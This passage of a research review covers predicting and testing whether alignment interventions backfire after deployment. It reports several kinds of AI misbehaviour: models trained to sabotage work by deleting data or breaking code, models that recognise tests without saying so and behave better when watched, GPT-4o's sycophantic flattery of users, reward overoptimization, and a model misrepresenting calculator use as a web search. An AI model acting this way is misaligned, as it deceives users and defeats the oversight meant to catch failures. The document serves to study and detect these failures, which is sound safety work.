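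The forecasts explained 90% of the variation in how groups of features changed, or 58% when each forecast was for one kind of prompt. Both figures come from prompts in the training data set, so they don't measure how well the method works in a new environment. But the analysis also found training pairs that favored complying with unsafe requests, and the trained models refused fewer harmful requests on separate benchmarks. The analysis therefore correctly forecast the direction of a change outside the training data, though for only one data set.

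In *From Data to Behavior* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the researchers imitate the effect of training without changing the model. They average the model's internal activity over the training examples to get a vector h, then add a multiple of it to the activity a on each test question:

ã = a + αh

They applied this to data meant to make a model name a particular animal, person or place as its favorite, even though the data looked unrelated to it. The table shows how often one model named the intended favorite.

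| Favorite | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The forecast was wrong in the only case where the rate of unsafe answers fell. It correctly predicted a rise for four further data sets, but a rule that always predicted a rise would have done equally well on all eight. The researchers also tried several values of α and reported the best result, which a developer can't do before training.

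The sign of the New York City result depends on the baseline. After fine-tuning on ordinary data, the same model named the city 0.8% of the time. Fine-tuning on the New York City data instead gave a rate 2.6 points higher, as the method predicted. The method did not predict the much larger drop that fine-tuning on either data set caused.

### Directions inside the model

Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed persona vectors in 2025 as a way to track a character trait inside a model. The vector v for a trait is the model's average internal activity in responses that show the trait, minus the average in responses that don't. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes how developers can use it to screen training data. For each example, they compare the activity for the training response, a_train, with the activity for the model's own response, a_base:

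projection difference = (a_train − a_base) · v / ‖v‖

A positive value suggests that the example will strengthen the trait. The measure predicts the direction of the change before training, but only for traits the developer thinks to check. A low score for malice, for example, does not predict whether the model will become worse at admitting ignorance.

OpenAI's misaligned-persona features are mainly useful after training has begun. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after fine-tuning on wrong advice. From 2.1 million features, they selected 1,000 whose activity had increased, then strengthened each one in the original model to see whether it caused misbehavior. A "toxic persona" feature, which is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, was the most effective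 at causing it.

OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes a feature whose activity separated aligned from misaligned models and sometimes rose before the models' answers showed any misalignment. But the researchers found the feature by studying many of the same models, so this is only weak evidence about new ones. The paper presents an early-warning system as a possible future use.

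Removing a misalignment direction found in one model can increase misalignment in another. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one copy of a model on insecure code and another on bad medical advice. Removing the medical model's own misalignment direction from its activity lowered its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the code model's direction instead raised the rate to 15.3%. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) likewise found only limited evidence that emergent misalignment has a stable internal signature.

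Distance from the training data was a better predictor in Li and colleagues' experiments. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far each test prompt was from the average training prompt in the model's internal activity. Across 12 combinations of model and data set, prompts closer to the training data produced more harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average correlation of −0.73. They averaged the prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported the best-performing layer of each model, both of which tend to strengthen a correlation. Distance did not predict how rewording a prompt would change the answers. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) also found that activity before fine-tuning predicted alignment scores after it. These results help predict where training on bad data will cause harm, but they don't show whether training on good data will make behavior worse in a new environment.

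How well a model behaves before training does not reliably predict a reversal either. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), models that initially misbehaved less still became misaligned after harmful fine-tuning. In Chen, Lee and colleagues' benchmark, a forecast based only on the model's initial failure rate ranked cases correctly 41% of the time, worse than chance.

A steering vector is a direction that developers add to a model's internal activity while it answers, to strengthen or weaken a behavior. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) found that the effect varies greatly between inputs and is reversed for some, so a vector that works on average can still have the wrong sign for a particular prompt.

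The vectors also transferred less well when the desired behavior was unusual for the model, which is often when developers want to use them. A later study, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), examines geometric signs of unreliability, such as disagreement among the directions derived from individual examples. It sets a long-term goal of predicting from a description whether steering will work.

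### Task similarity and influence

Task-affinity scores measure directly whether learning one task helps another. In *Efficiently Identifying Task Groupings for Multi-Task Learning* (2021), one network trains on all the tasks together, while the researchers record how a step on task A would change the loss on task B. A simple version of the score is

affinity(A → B) = 1 − (B's loss after the step) / (B's loss before the step)

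A positive score means the step helps B. Averaging the scores over training shows which tasks to group together. With ten tasks, this avoids training a separate network for each of the 1,023 possible groups. *Task Grouping for Automated Multi-Task Machine Learning via Task Affinity Prediction* (2023) instead trains a model to predict the benefit of joint training from gains measured on other task groups.

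Both methods predict a sign, but they need data from the task whose performance might drop. They also rely on the one-step gradient formula, which becomes unreliable over long training. Gradient conflict predicted the final scores poorly in both Ding and colleagues' language model and Jiang, Luo and colleagues' small networks.

*Why Better Cross-Lingual Alignment Fails for Better Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) found a clearer pattern in models trained to represent different languages similarly. The gradient for this goal generally pointed in a similar direction to the gradient for classifying sentences, but was often perpendicular or opposed to the one for labeling parts of speech. This helps explain why the training suits some tasks better than others, but it doesn't predict what will happen on new tasks.

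Overlap between tasks can even be a warning sign. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) examined 24 pairs of very different tasks, such as sentiment analysis and translation. The more internal components two tasks shared, the more fine-tuning on one hurt performance on the other. Freezing the shared components recovered part of the lost performance, which suggests that changes to those components caused some of the harm.

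Influence functions estimate the effect of individual training examples. Suppose a developer gives one example a small extra weight ε and trains the model to its new optimum. The loss on a test question then changes by approximately

−ε g_testᵀ H⁻¹ g_train

where g_train and g_test are the gradients for the training example and the test question, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. The matrix can reverse the prediction. Let g_train = (3, 1) and g_test = (−2, 1), as in the earlier example of conflicting tasks. Their inner product is −5, so a single step on the training example raises the test loss. Now suppose that H has 10 and 0.5 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Then H⁻¹g_train = (0.3, 2), and its inner product with g_test is +1.4, so extra weight on the example should lower the test loss. The steep curvature keeps the first parameter, where the gradients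 conflict, from moving far.

For a large language model, H is too big to compute exactly, so researchers approximate it or trace behavior to training data in other ways. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that a single kind of method may give an incomplete view, and that someone could pick the method that supports the claim they want to make. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) adds that the examples that have influenced a model most so far are not necessarily the best ones to train on next.

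*Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr, 2026) provides the most relevant test, using a related method to analyze how 200 training pairs affected refusal in a small model. Retraining without the pairs the method flagged raised accuracy by up to 4.5 points compared with training on all the pairs. This supports using such methods to find harmful examples, but it doesn't test whether they can predict a sign reversal in a new environment.

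### Performance on familiar data

A model that does better on familiar data usually does better on shifted data too. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found strong correlations between the two accuracies for many image models and shifts, including satellite and wildlife photographs. If every model lay exactly on a rising line relating the two, any training that raised accuracy on familiar data would also raise it on shifted data, so sign reversals would be impossible. The correlation was weaker for some artificial image distortions and for images of tissue.

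Models that perform better on data like their training data sometimes perform worse on data from a different distribution. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) connects this inverse correlation to shortcuts and severe distribution shifts. It reports an inverse correlation on three benchmarks for judging whether one sentence follows from another, where shortcuts are common, but a positive correlation for question answering, where the shifts are milder.

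Colored MNIST shows how an inversion can arise. Suppose a network follows color on a share w of the images and shape on the rest, and is right a% of the time when it uses shape. Color is right 85% of the time on average in training and 10% in the test, so the network's accuracy in percent is

familiar accuracy = (1 − w)a + 85w
shifted accuracy = (1 − w)a + 10w

| Accuracy when using shape | Share of images judged by color | Familiar accuracy | Shifted accuracy |
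|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 20% | 69% | 54% |
| 75% | 20% | 77% | 62% |
| 75% | 50% | 80% | 42.5% |
| 75% | 80% | 83% | 23% |

Between the first two rows, the network gets better at recognizing shapes, and both accuracies rise. From the second row down, it relies increasingly on color, so familiar accuracy rises while shifted accuracy falls. Whether the two accuracies move together or in opposite directions therefore depends on whether the models differ mainly in skill or in their use of the shortcut.

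*Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) points to noisy data as another cause. To fit wrong labels, a model has to rely on irrelevant details. Relying on them may lower accuracy only slightly on familiar data but much more when those details change.

An inversion can also occur with correctly labeled natural images. *Deconstructing Distributions* (2022) assembled 1,000 such images on which many standard models lost about 20 points of accuracy as they improved from 60% to 80% on the usual test. The researchers chose the images to produce this result, so the result shows that such a set exists but doesn't show how often developers will encounter one.

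When developers select a method because it does well in a familiar environment, that performance is an especially poor guide to how the method will do in a new one. In the automated search for alignment methods, the methods that scored best on a single benchmark made seven of 12 other scores worse.

### The amount and variety of training

Continued optimization can turn a benefit into harm even if the environment stays the same. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studied this with two reward models. One stood in for human judgment and supplied the true reward. The other, the proxy, was trained to imitate the first from a limited number of examples. The researchers then optimized a language model's responses for the proxy's score.

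The true reward rose at first, because the two reward models agreed about most ordinary responses. With more optimization, the language model increasingly produced responses that the proxy overrated, and the true reward fell. For reinforcement learning, the gain in true reward follows the curve

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where α and β are positive constants. The distance d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's output probabilities have moved from the original ones.

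The gain peaks where its derivative, α − β − β log d, is zero, at d = e^(α/β − 1). It returns to zero at d = e^(α/β), about 2.7 times as far from the start. Between these points, more training lowers the gain, but the model is still better than the original. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, for example, the gain peaks at 1.36 when d is 2.7, falls to zero at 7.4, and reaches −1.5 at 10. Even when the gain is negative, this is a case of a wrong metric and not a strict sign reversal, because the proxy and the true reward are different scores.

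*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits methods that don't train a separate reward model. Correcting for response length didn't prevent the decline and may have made it worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) found that the highest achievable gain grew roughly in line with √(log M) as M, the number of human-style comparisons used to train the proxy, rose from 600 to 300,000. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), this 500-fold increase in data would raise it by only about 40%. These curves can help a developer decide when to stop, but fitting them requires measuring the true reward.

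Emergent misalignment also depends on the amount of training. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), models learned the narrow task before they became broadly misaligned. Stopping early avoided the misalignment in most cases and kept over 90% of the task performance. To know when to stop, developers have to test intermediate versions of the model in an environment where the misalignment shows. The misalignment appeared consistently in only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. But smaller models aren't necessarily safe, since Li and colleagues produced it in models with 14 to 32 billion parameters.

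The variety of training sources, which developers know before they start, may help predict a reversal. The robot correctors did less harm as the number of source tasks rose from 2 to 112, and alignment methods selected on several benchmarks improved scores on unseen ones. But one corrector with 16 source tasks still did harm in unfamiliar scenes. The number of sources matters less if they all share the feature that changes in deployment, and no study has established how much variety is enough.

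### Ranking the predictors

The table ranks the predictors by strength of evidence, first those that can predict the sign of an effect and then those that predict only its size or location.

| Predictor | Available | Forecasts | Evidence on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI reading of the data, combined with past failure rates | Before training | Sign: whether a failure will increase | 426 cases with new models and data |
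| Features of preferred and rejected responses | Before training | Sign and size | One data set, mostly familiar prompts |
| Variety of training sources | Before training | Sign: lower risk of harm | A few experiments, no tested threshold |
| Persona vectors and features | Before or during training | Sign, for a chosen trait | Few independent tests, and some directions don't transfer |
| Gradient agreement and task affinity | During training | Sign, for tasks with data | Weak in language models |
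| Influence functions | After some training | Sign, for single examples | No direct test on reversals |
| Over-optimization curve | After early measurements | Size of the gain and its peak | Fits several training methods |
| Familiar performance | After training | Size of shifted performance | Strong for many image shifts, wrong with shortcuts |
| Distance from the training data | Before training | Where harm is greatest | 12 settings, all with harmful data |

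No predictor in the table has passed a test on a varied set of interventions meant to make models safer. Such a test would need enough interventions whose effects reverse, and published studies rarely identify them.

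## How should an alignment intervention be tested before deployment?

Because no measurement reliably predicts a reversal, a developer has to look for one directly. The most informative test compares the trained model with an otherwise identical model that didn't receive the intervention, in environments unlike the training environment. The procedure has six steps:

1. Train a matched model without the intervention, from the same starting point and with the same compute.
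2. Decide how much harm would stop the release, before seeing any results.
3. Choose environments that differ in tools, language, conversation length and stakes, and keep some of them out of all development.
4. Add prompts that resemble the training data.
5. Run both models in every environment and report each result separately.
6. Repeat the training with several random seeds, the numbers that fix its chance elements, such as the order of examples.

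### Why each step matters

Comparing the new model with a matched model isolates the effect of the intervention, whereas an earlier release usually differs from the new model in many other ways. Jagadeesh and colleagues provide a good template with their comparison, in which only 5% of the training data differed.

Evaluators should test an intervention in varied environments because a benefit in one kind of task is weak evidence of a benefit in another. They should report results separately for each environment, since an average can hide a reversal or a rare but serious failure.

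Developers need to hold some environments out of development because they tend to keep adjusting a method until it passes the tests they can see. In one experiment, Jagadeesh and colleagues removed all health and science conversations from the special training data, and the model still outperformed the baseline on health evaluations. A held-out environment loses its value once developers change the training in response to its results, so they need a new one.

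Prompts that resemble the training data can expose conditional misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were poisoned fish recipes. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions and was as truthful as before. But when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. A developer can look for such failures by adding topics, formats and instructions from the training data to ordinary questions.

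### How many runs to compare

Suppose the baseline fails at a rate p₀ and the trained model at a rate p₁. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a two-sided test at the 5% level, each model needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

runs. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection.

| Baseline failure rate | Failure rate with the intervention | Runs per model |
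|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 200 |
| 10% | 13% | 1,770 |
| 1% | 1.3% | 19,800 |
| 0.1% | 0.13% | 200,000 |

The last three rows describe the same 30% increase in failures, which takes more runs to detect when failures are rarer. The formula also assumes that every run uses a new prompt. A developer who collects 1,770 answers to the same 20 prompts learns little about how the model responds to other prompts.

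Giving both models the same prompts can reduce the number. Suppose the intervention turns 4% of prompts from successes into failures and 1% from failures into successes. The failure rate still rises by 3 points, but the models differ on only 5% of prompts, and about 430 prompts are enough:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 − 0.03²) / 0.03² ≈ 430

If the two models' failures are unrelated, using the same prompts brings no saving.

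The limit on harm should apply to the largest increase that the data allow, not just to the measured increase. If two models each fail in 10% of 200 runs, the measured difference is zero, but the 95% interval is −5.9 to +5.9 points. With 1,770 runs per model, the interval is −2.0 to +2.0. A developer who tolerates an increase of at most 3 points could release the model only in the second case.

This rule is harder to pass when it applies to many environments. With 1,770 runs per model and a 10% failure rate, an intervention with no effect would pass in one environment about 85% of the time, but would pass in all of ten independent environments only about 19% of the time. Raising its chance of passing all ten to 80% takes about 3,150 runs per model in each environment. The developer should settle such details in advance, because it is easy to excuse a bad result after seeing it.

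More prompts don't help with differences between training runs. If failure rates vary between runs with a standard deviation of s points, detecting a true difference of d points takes about

k = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2s² / d²

training runs of each version, even with unlimited prompts. For a difference of 3 points, that is 2 runs if s is 1 point and 16 if s is 3 points. These numbers are slightly too low, because they assume that the developer already knows s. Dubiński and colleagues usually trained three models per setting, and six in some settings where the misalignment rate followed an unexpected pattern. Small fine-tuning experiments can afford this, but it is much harder for the largest models.

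### How many environments to test

Suppose an intervention is tested in ten environments drawn at random from a set of similar ones, and none shows a reversal. If the effect reverses in a share q of all similar environments, the chance of this result is (1 − q)¹⁰, which is 5% when q is about 26%. The 95% upper confidence limit on q is therefore about 26%. Bringing this limit below 10% takes 29 environments without a reversal, and bringing it below 5% takes 59. If the effect does reverse in one of the ten, the limit is 39%.

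The calculation assumes that the developer draws the environments at random from those the model will be used in and measures each sign correctly, but neither is usually true. Developers choose environments they can build and grade, and ten coding tasks with the same tools may provide little more evidence than one. Chance can also make a small effect appear to have the wrong sign.

Political scientists have developed a sign-generalization test, which estimates in how many of the tested settings an effect keeps its sign. For K environments, it works as follows:

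1. In each environment, calculate a one-sided p-value, the probability of a result at least this favorable if the intervention has no benefit there.
2. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
3. Multiply the smallest by K, the next by K − 1, and so on, down to 1 for the largest.
4. If an adjusted value is smaller than the one before it, raise it to match.

The adjusted value in row r is the p-value for the claim that the effect is positive in at least r environments. In this invented example with six environments, every effect has a standard error of 4 points.

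| Environment | Effect, in points | One-sided p-value | Multiplier | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short English chats | +12 | 0.0013 | 6 | 0.008 |
| Web browsing | +10 | 0.0062 | 5 | 0.031 |
| Long conversations | +10 | 0.0062 | 4 | 0.031 |
| Chats in Japanese | +9 | 0.0122 | 3 | 0.037 |
| Office tools | +8 | 0.0228 | 2 | 0.046 |
| Medical questions | −2 | 0.6915 | 1 | 0.69 |

At the 5% level, the intervention helps in at least five of the six environments. To conclude that at least five effects are positive, we have to rule out that only four are. If only four were, two environments would have no benefit and either could produce a small p-value by luck, which the multiplier of 2 in the fifth row accounts for. The test remains valid when the results are correlated, as they will be if all the environments use the same two models.

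The table doesn't show that training makes the model worse at medical questions, since a test for harm gives a p-value of 0.31 even before any correction. The developer should run more medical prompts before concluding whether the sign has flipped.

Extending the conclusion to an untested environment also requires assuming that the effect there lies between the smallest and largest effects in the tested environments. Under this assumption, if all the tested effects are positive, the new one must be positive too. The tested environments don't need to be a random sample, but the developer needs to look for extremes by including environments where the intervention seems most likely to fail, such as very long conversations or unfamiliar tools. Even then, the assumption fails if deployment is more extreme than any test.

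### When the test score is only a stand-in

Even a correctly measured benefit can mislead if the score is only a stand-in for the outcome that matters. Medical researchers call such a stand-in a surrogate. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* gives the example of a drug for ventricular arrhythmias, a kind of irregular heartbeat. The drug was approved because it reduced these arrhythmias, which were associated with cardiac death. Later trials found that it significantly increased the risk of cardiac death.

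This is the surrogate paradox: a treatment improves the surrogate, a better surrogate goes with a better outcome, and yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. Standard statistical checks on a surrogate don't fully rule it out. The statistician Tyler VanderWeele analyzed the paradox in 2013 and described conditions that would prevent it. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* presents three questions he proposed, which also apply to AI training:

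- Could the treatment harm the outcome in a way that bypasses the surrogate? Training might raise a model's score for honesty, for example, and also make it withhold useful help.
- Could something else explain why the surrogate and the outcome go together? More capable models may score higher on a test and also behave better in use, even if raising the score by itself does no good.
- Could the treatment change the surrogate in different cases from those where the surrogate affects the outcome?

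An invented example shows how the last of these can reverse a sign. Suppose a developer uses users' approval as a surrogate for sound advice. In half of all conversations, people just chat, and training raises approval by 20 points without affecting anything else. In the other half, they ask for advice, and training lowers approval and the soundness of the advice by 4 points each. Average approval rises by 8 points, while average soundness falls by 2.

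The paradox, like other cases of a wrong metric, isn't strictly a sign reversal, but the result is much the same for a developer who sees only the surrogate.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o in April 2025 is the best-known case of good test results followed by bad behavior in deployment. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. GPT-4o was then a main model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

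A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the checks before release. Offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off but didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process, and it decided to launch because of the positive signals from users.

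The omission is striking because OpenAI had already written that its models should not be sycophantic. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, has a section against sycophancy.

OpenAI believes several changes combined to cause the problem, although each had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. Together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first account, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), OpenAI said it "focused too much on short-term feedback".

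This looks like the surrogate paradox, with users' approval as the surrogate. It may also have been a sign reversal, but we can't tell because neither account gives sycophancy scores from training or for a matched model. The explanation is also only OpenAI's early assessment. Testing it would require training versions that each leave out one of the changes. Three changes would require four models, including one with all the changes, or eight to test every combination.

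OpenAI began the release on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. By Sunday something was clearly wrong, so the company changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Afterwards, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to blocking launches over problems such as deception and unreliability, even when the evidence is a tester's judgment and the A/B results look good. It planned an earlier "alpha" phase with volunteers for some releases. These changes address the missing measurement and the decision to overrule the testers, but they don't include matched training runs.

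### Automated audits

Laboratories now combine several kinds of checks. The table of contents of one Anthropic system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) lists reports from pilot use, monitoring of use inside the company, a review of the training data and an automated behavioral audit, in which an AI agent puts the model through many scenarios and scores its behavior. Anthropic has released Petri, a tool for running such audits.

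*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) measures how well these audits work. The researchers trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code. They then ran Petri on these and two harmless models, using about 700 starting instructions. A human auditor who didn't know which models were which studied the results and classified all five correctly within two hours.

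On its own, the automated part flagged only one of the three saboteurs. It had produced clear evidence against the other two, including explicit statements of their intent, but this evidence was lost in summaries and averages over thousands of conversations. The auditor found it by reading the conversations with the highest scores for worrying behavior. A developer testing for reversals should likewise read individual failures and not rely only on average effects.

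The experiment was small, and guessing by coin flip would classify all five models correctly one time in 32. The saboteurs also had not been trained to hide their behavior. More importantly, detecting deliberate sabotage is different from detecting a modest increase in an ordinary failure. The scores depend on a deliberately hostile mix of scenarios, so Treutlein and colleagues consider them meaningful only for comparing models.

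Anthropic compares its models in this way. It reports that its audit of Claude Mythos 5.1 showed a slight regression in overall misaligned behavior. OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on difficult requests from real use and from human attackers, and found Astra safer. Neither comparison isolates the effect of a single intervention.

### Replaying real conversations

A replay tests a new model on real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take conversations with an earlier OpenAI model, cut each one off after a user message, and have the new model write the next response. An AI grader counts the failures to forecast failure rates after release, and the researchers later compare these forecasts with the actual rates. They studied about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

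When a failure's frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases. Predictions from a set of prompts that had caused trouble in the past were correct in only 7. With only 13 cases, the 95% interval for replay's accuracy is wide, running from about 64% to almost 100%.

Predicting how often each failure would occur was harder. For GPT-5.4, replay beat a forecast of no change in 11 of 20 categories, and its average score was no better. It did better in the categories with large changes, beating that forecast in 8 of 11. The biggest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched the web. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the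 replay software and the real product.

Replaying real user messages has been used to compare successive releases, and the same method would work for two models that differ only in the intervention. If both models answered the same messages, the difference between their failure rates would estimate the intervention's effect on current users. The replay covers only one response, so it can't show how users would react to it, which matters if the harm builds up over a conversation.

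Outside researchers usually don't have private conversations to replay, as OpenAI acknowledges. Williams and colleagues therefore tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Predictions based on WildChat about which of two models would behave better were right 63.9% of the time. Its estimates of failure rates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent data. WildChat is therefore useful for finding large problems but too inaccurate for small effects.

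### Staged release and rollback

A staged release gives the new model to a small share of users first. It provides the best evidence about deployment if the company randomly assigns users to the new model or a matched baseline over the same period. Comparing the weeks before and after a release is less reliable. In OpenAI's data, failure rates for a typical category varied more within one release than between successive releases, though system prompt changes complicate that comparison.

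Random assignment also provides enough data to study fairly rare failures. Detecting an increase from 10 to 15 cases per 100,000 responses takes about 785,000 responses from each model. At one response per person, 0.3% of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users in 2025 could have provided enough responses for both models within a week.

An A/B test has to measure the right behavior. OpenAI A/B tested its GPT-4o update, but tracked ratings, preferences and usage instead of sycophancy. Rolling back a harmful model limits how long people use it, but it can't undo the effects of bad advice they have already followed or restore files that an agent has deleted.

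### What tests can't settle

A model may behave better when it recognizes a test. Williams and colleagues asked separate copies of GPT-5.2 to judge whether records of its behavior came from tests. The copies judged at least 98.9% of records from each group of conventional tests to be tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. This similarity to real conversations is one of replay's main advantages.

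Models don't always mention that they have recognized a test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 also recognizes evaluations at a significant rate and doesn't always say so.

If a model can recognize tests, an intervention that increases failures in real use can appear to reduce them. Suppose a model never fails when it recognizes a test. Before training, it recognizes half of the tests and fails 10% of the time otherwise, including in real use, so its measured failure rate is 5%. If training raises recognition to 80% and the failure rate in real use to 13%, the measured rate falls to 2.6%. The intervention appears to nearly halve failures although it makes them more common in real use. To detect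 this, a developer can measure how often the model recognizes each test before and after training, but the result depends on how accurately the developer can detect recognition.

A catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. When a test finds no failures in n independent runs, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, or three per million after a million runs. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting the estimate for the oversampling. This helps only if the developer can tell which conversations are risky.

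Tests based on past use can't cover uses that don't exist yet. New tools give a model new ways to fail, and people change what they ask for. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI observed that many people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen much less of a year earlier. Testing before release therefore can't replace monitoring a model in use and investigating incidents, which the UK AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* lists as the other parts of oversight.

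### The cost of matched models

The cost of training is probably a bigger obstacle to the full procedure than the cost of testing. Testing two models in ten environments, with 3,150 runs per model in each, takes 63,000 runs, far fewer than the 1.3 million conversations that OpenAI analyzed. Long agent tasks cost more per run, but training a second copy of a frontier model could cost much more. Laboratories don't appear to have published figures for this cost.

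If the intervention comes late in training, a developer doesn't have to repeat the earlier stages, because the models with and without it can start from the same saved version. Suppose the stage with the intervention uses 10% of the total compute. Repeating that stage once without the intervention adds another 10%. Running it three times with the intervention and three times without adds 50%, since five of the six runs are extra. Several interventions can also share a baseline, so testing five with one run each takes six runs instead of ten.

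Cheaper substitutes all give up some information:

| Substitute | What it saves | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Previous release as the baseline | The entire matched run | Mixes the intervention with every other change |
| Shorter matched runs | Most of the training stage | Misses harm that appears only after long training |
| Smaller models | Most of the compute, so several seeds are affordable | The sign can differ between model sizes |
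| Predictors of harm | Some of the testing | None has proved reliable for reversals |

Results from a smaller model may not hold for a larger one. BabyAI training, for example, had opposite effects on the WebShop scores of two agents of different sizes. Small models and predictors are therefore better for deciding which interventions and environments need further testing than for approving a release. If a developer can do only one matched run at full scale, it should test the final combination of changes, because GPT-4o's changes had each looked beneficial on their own.
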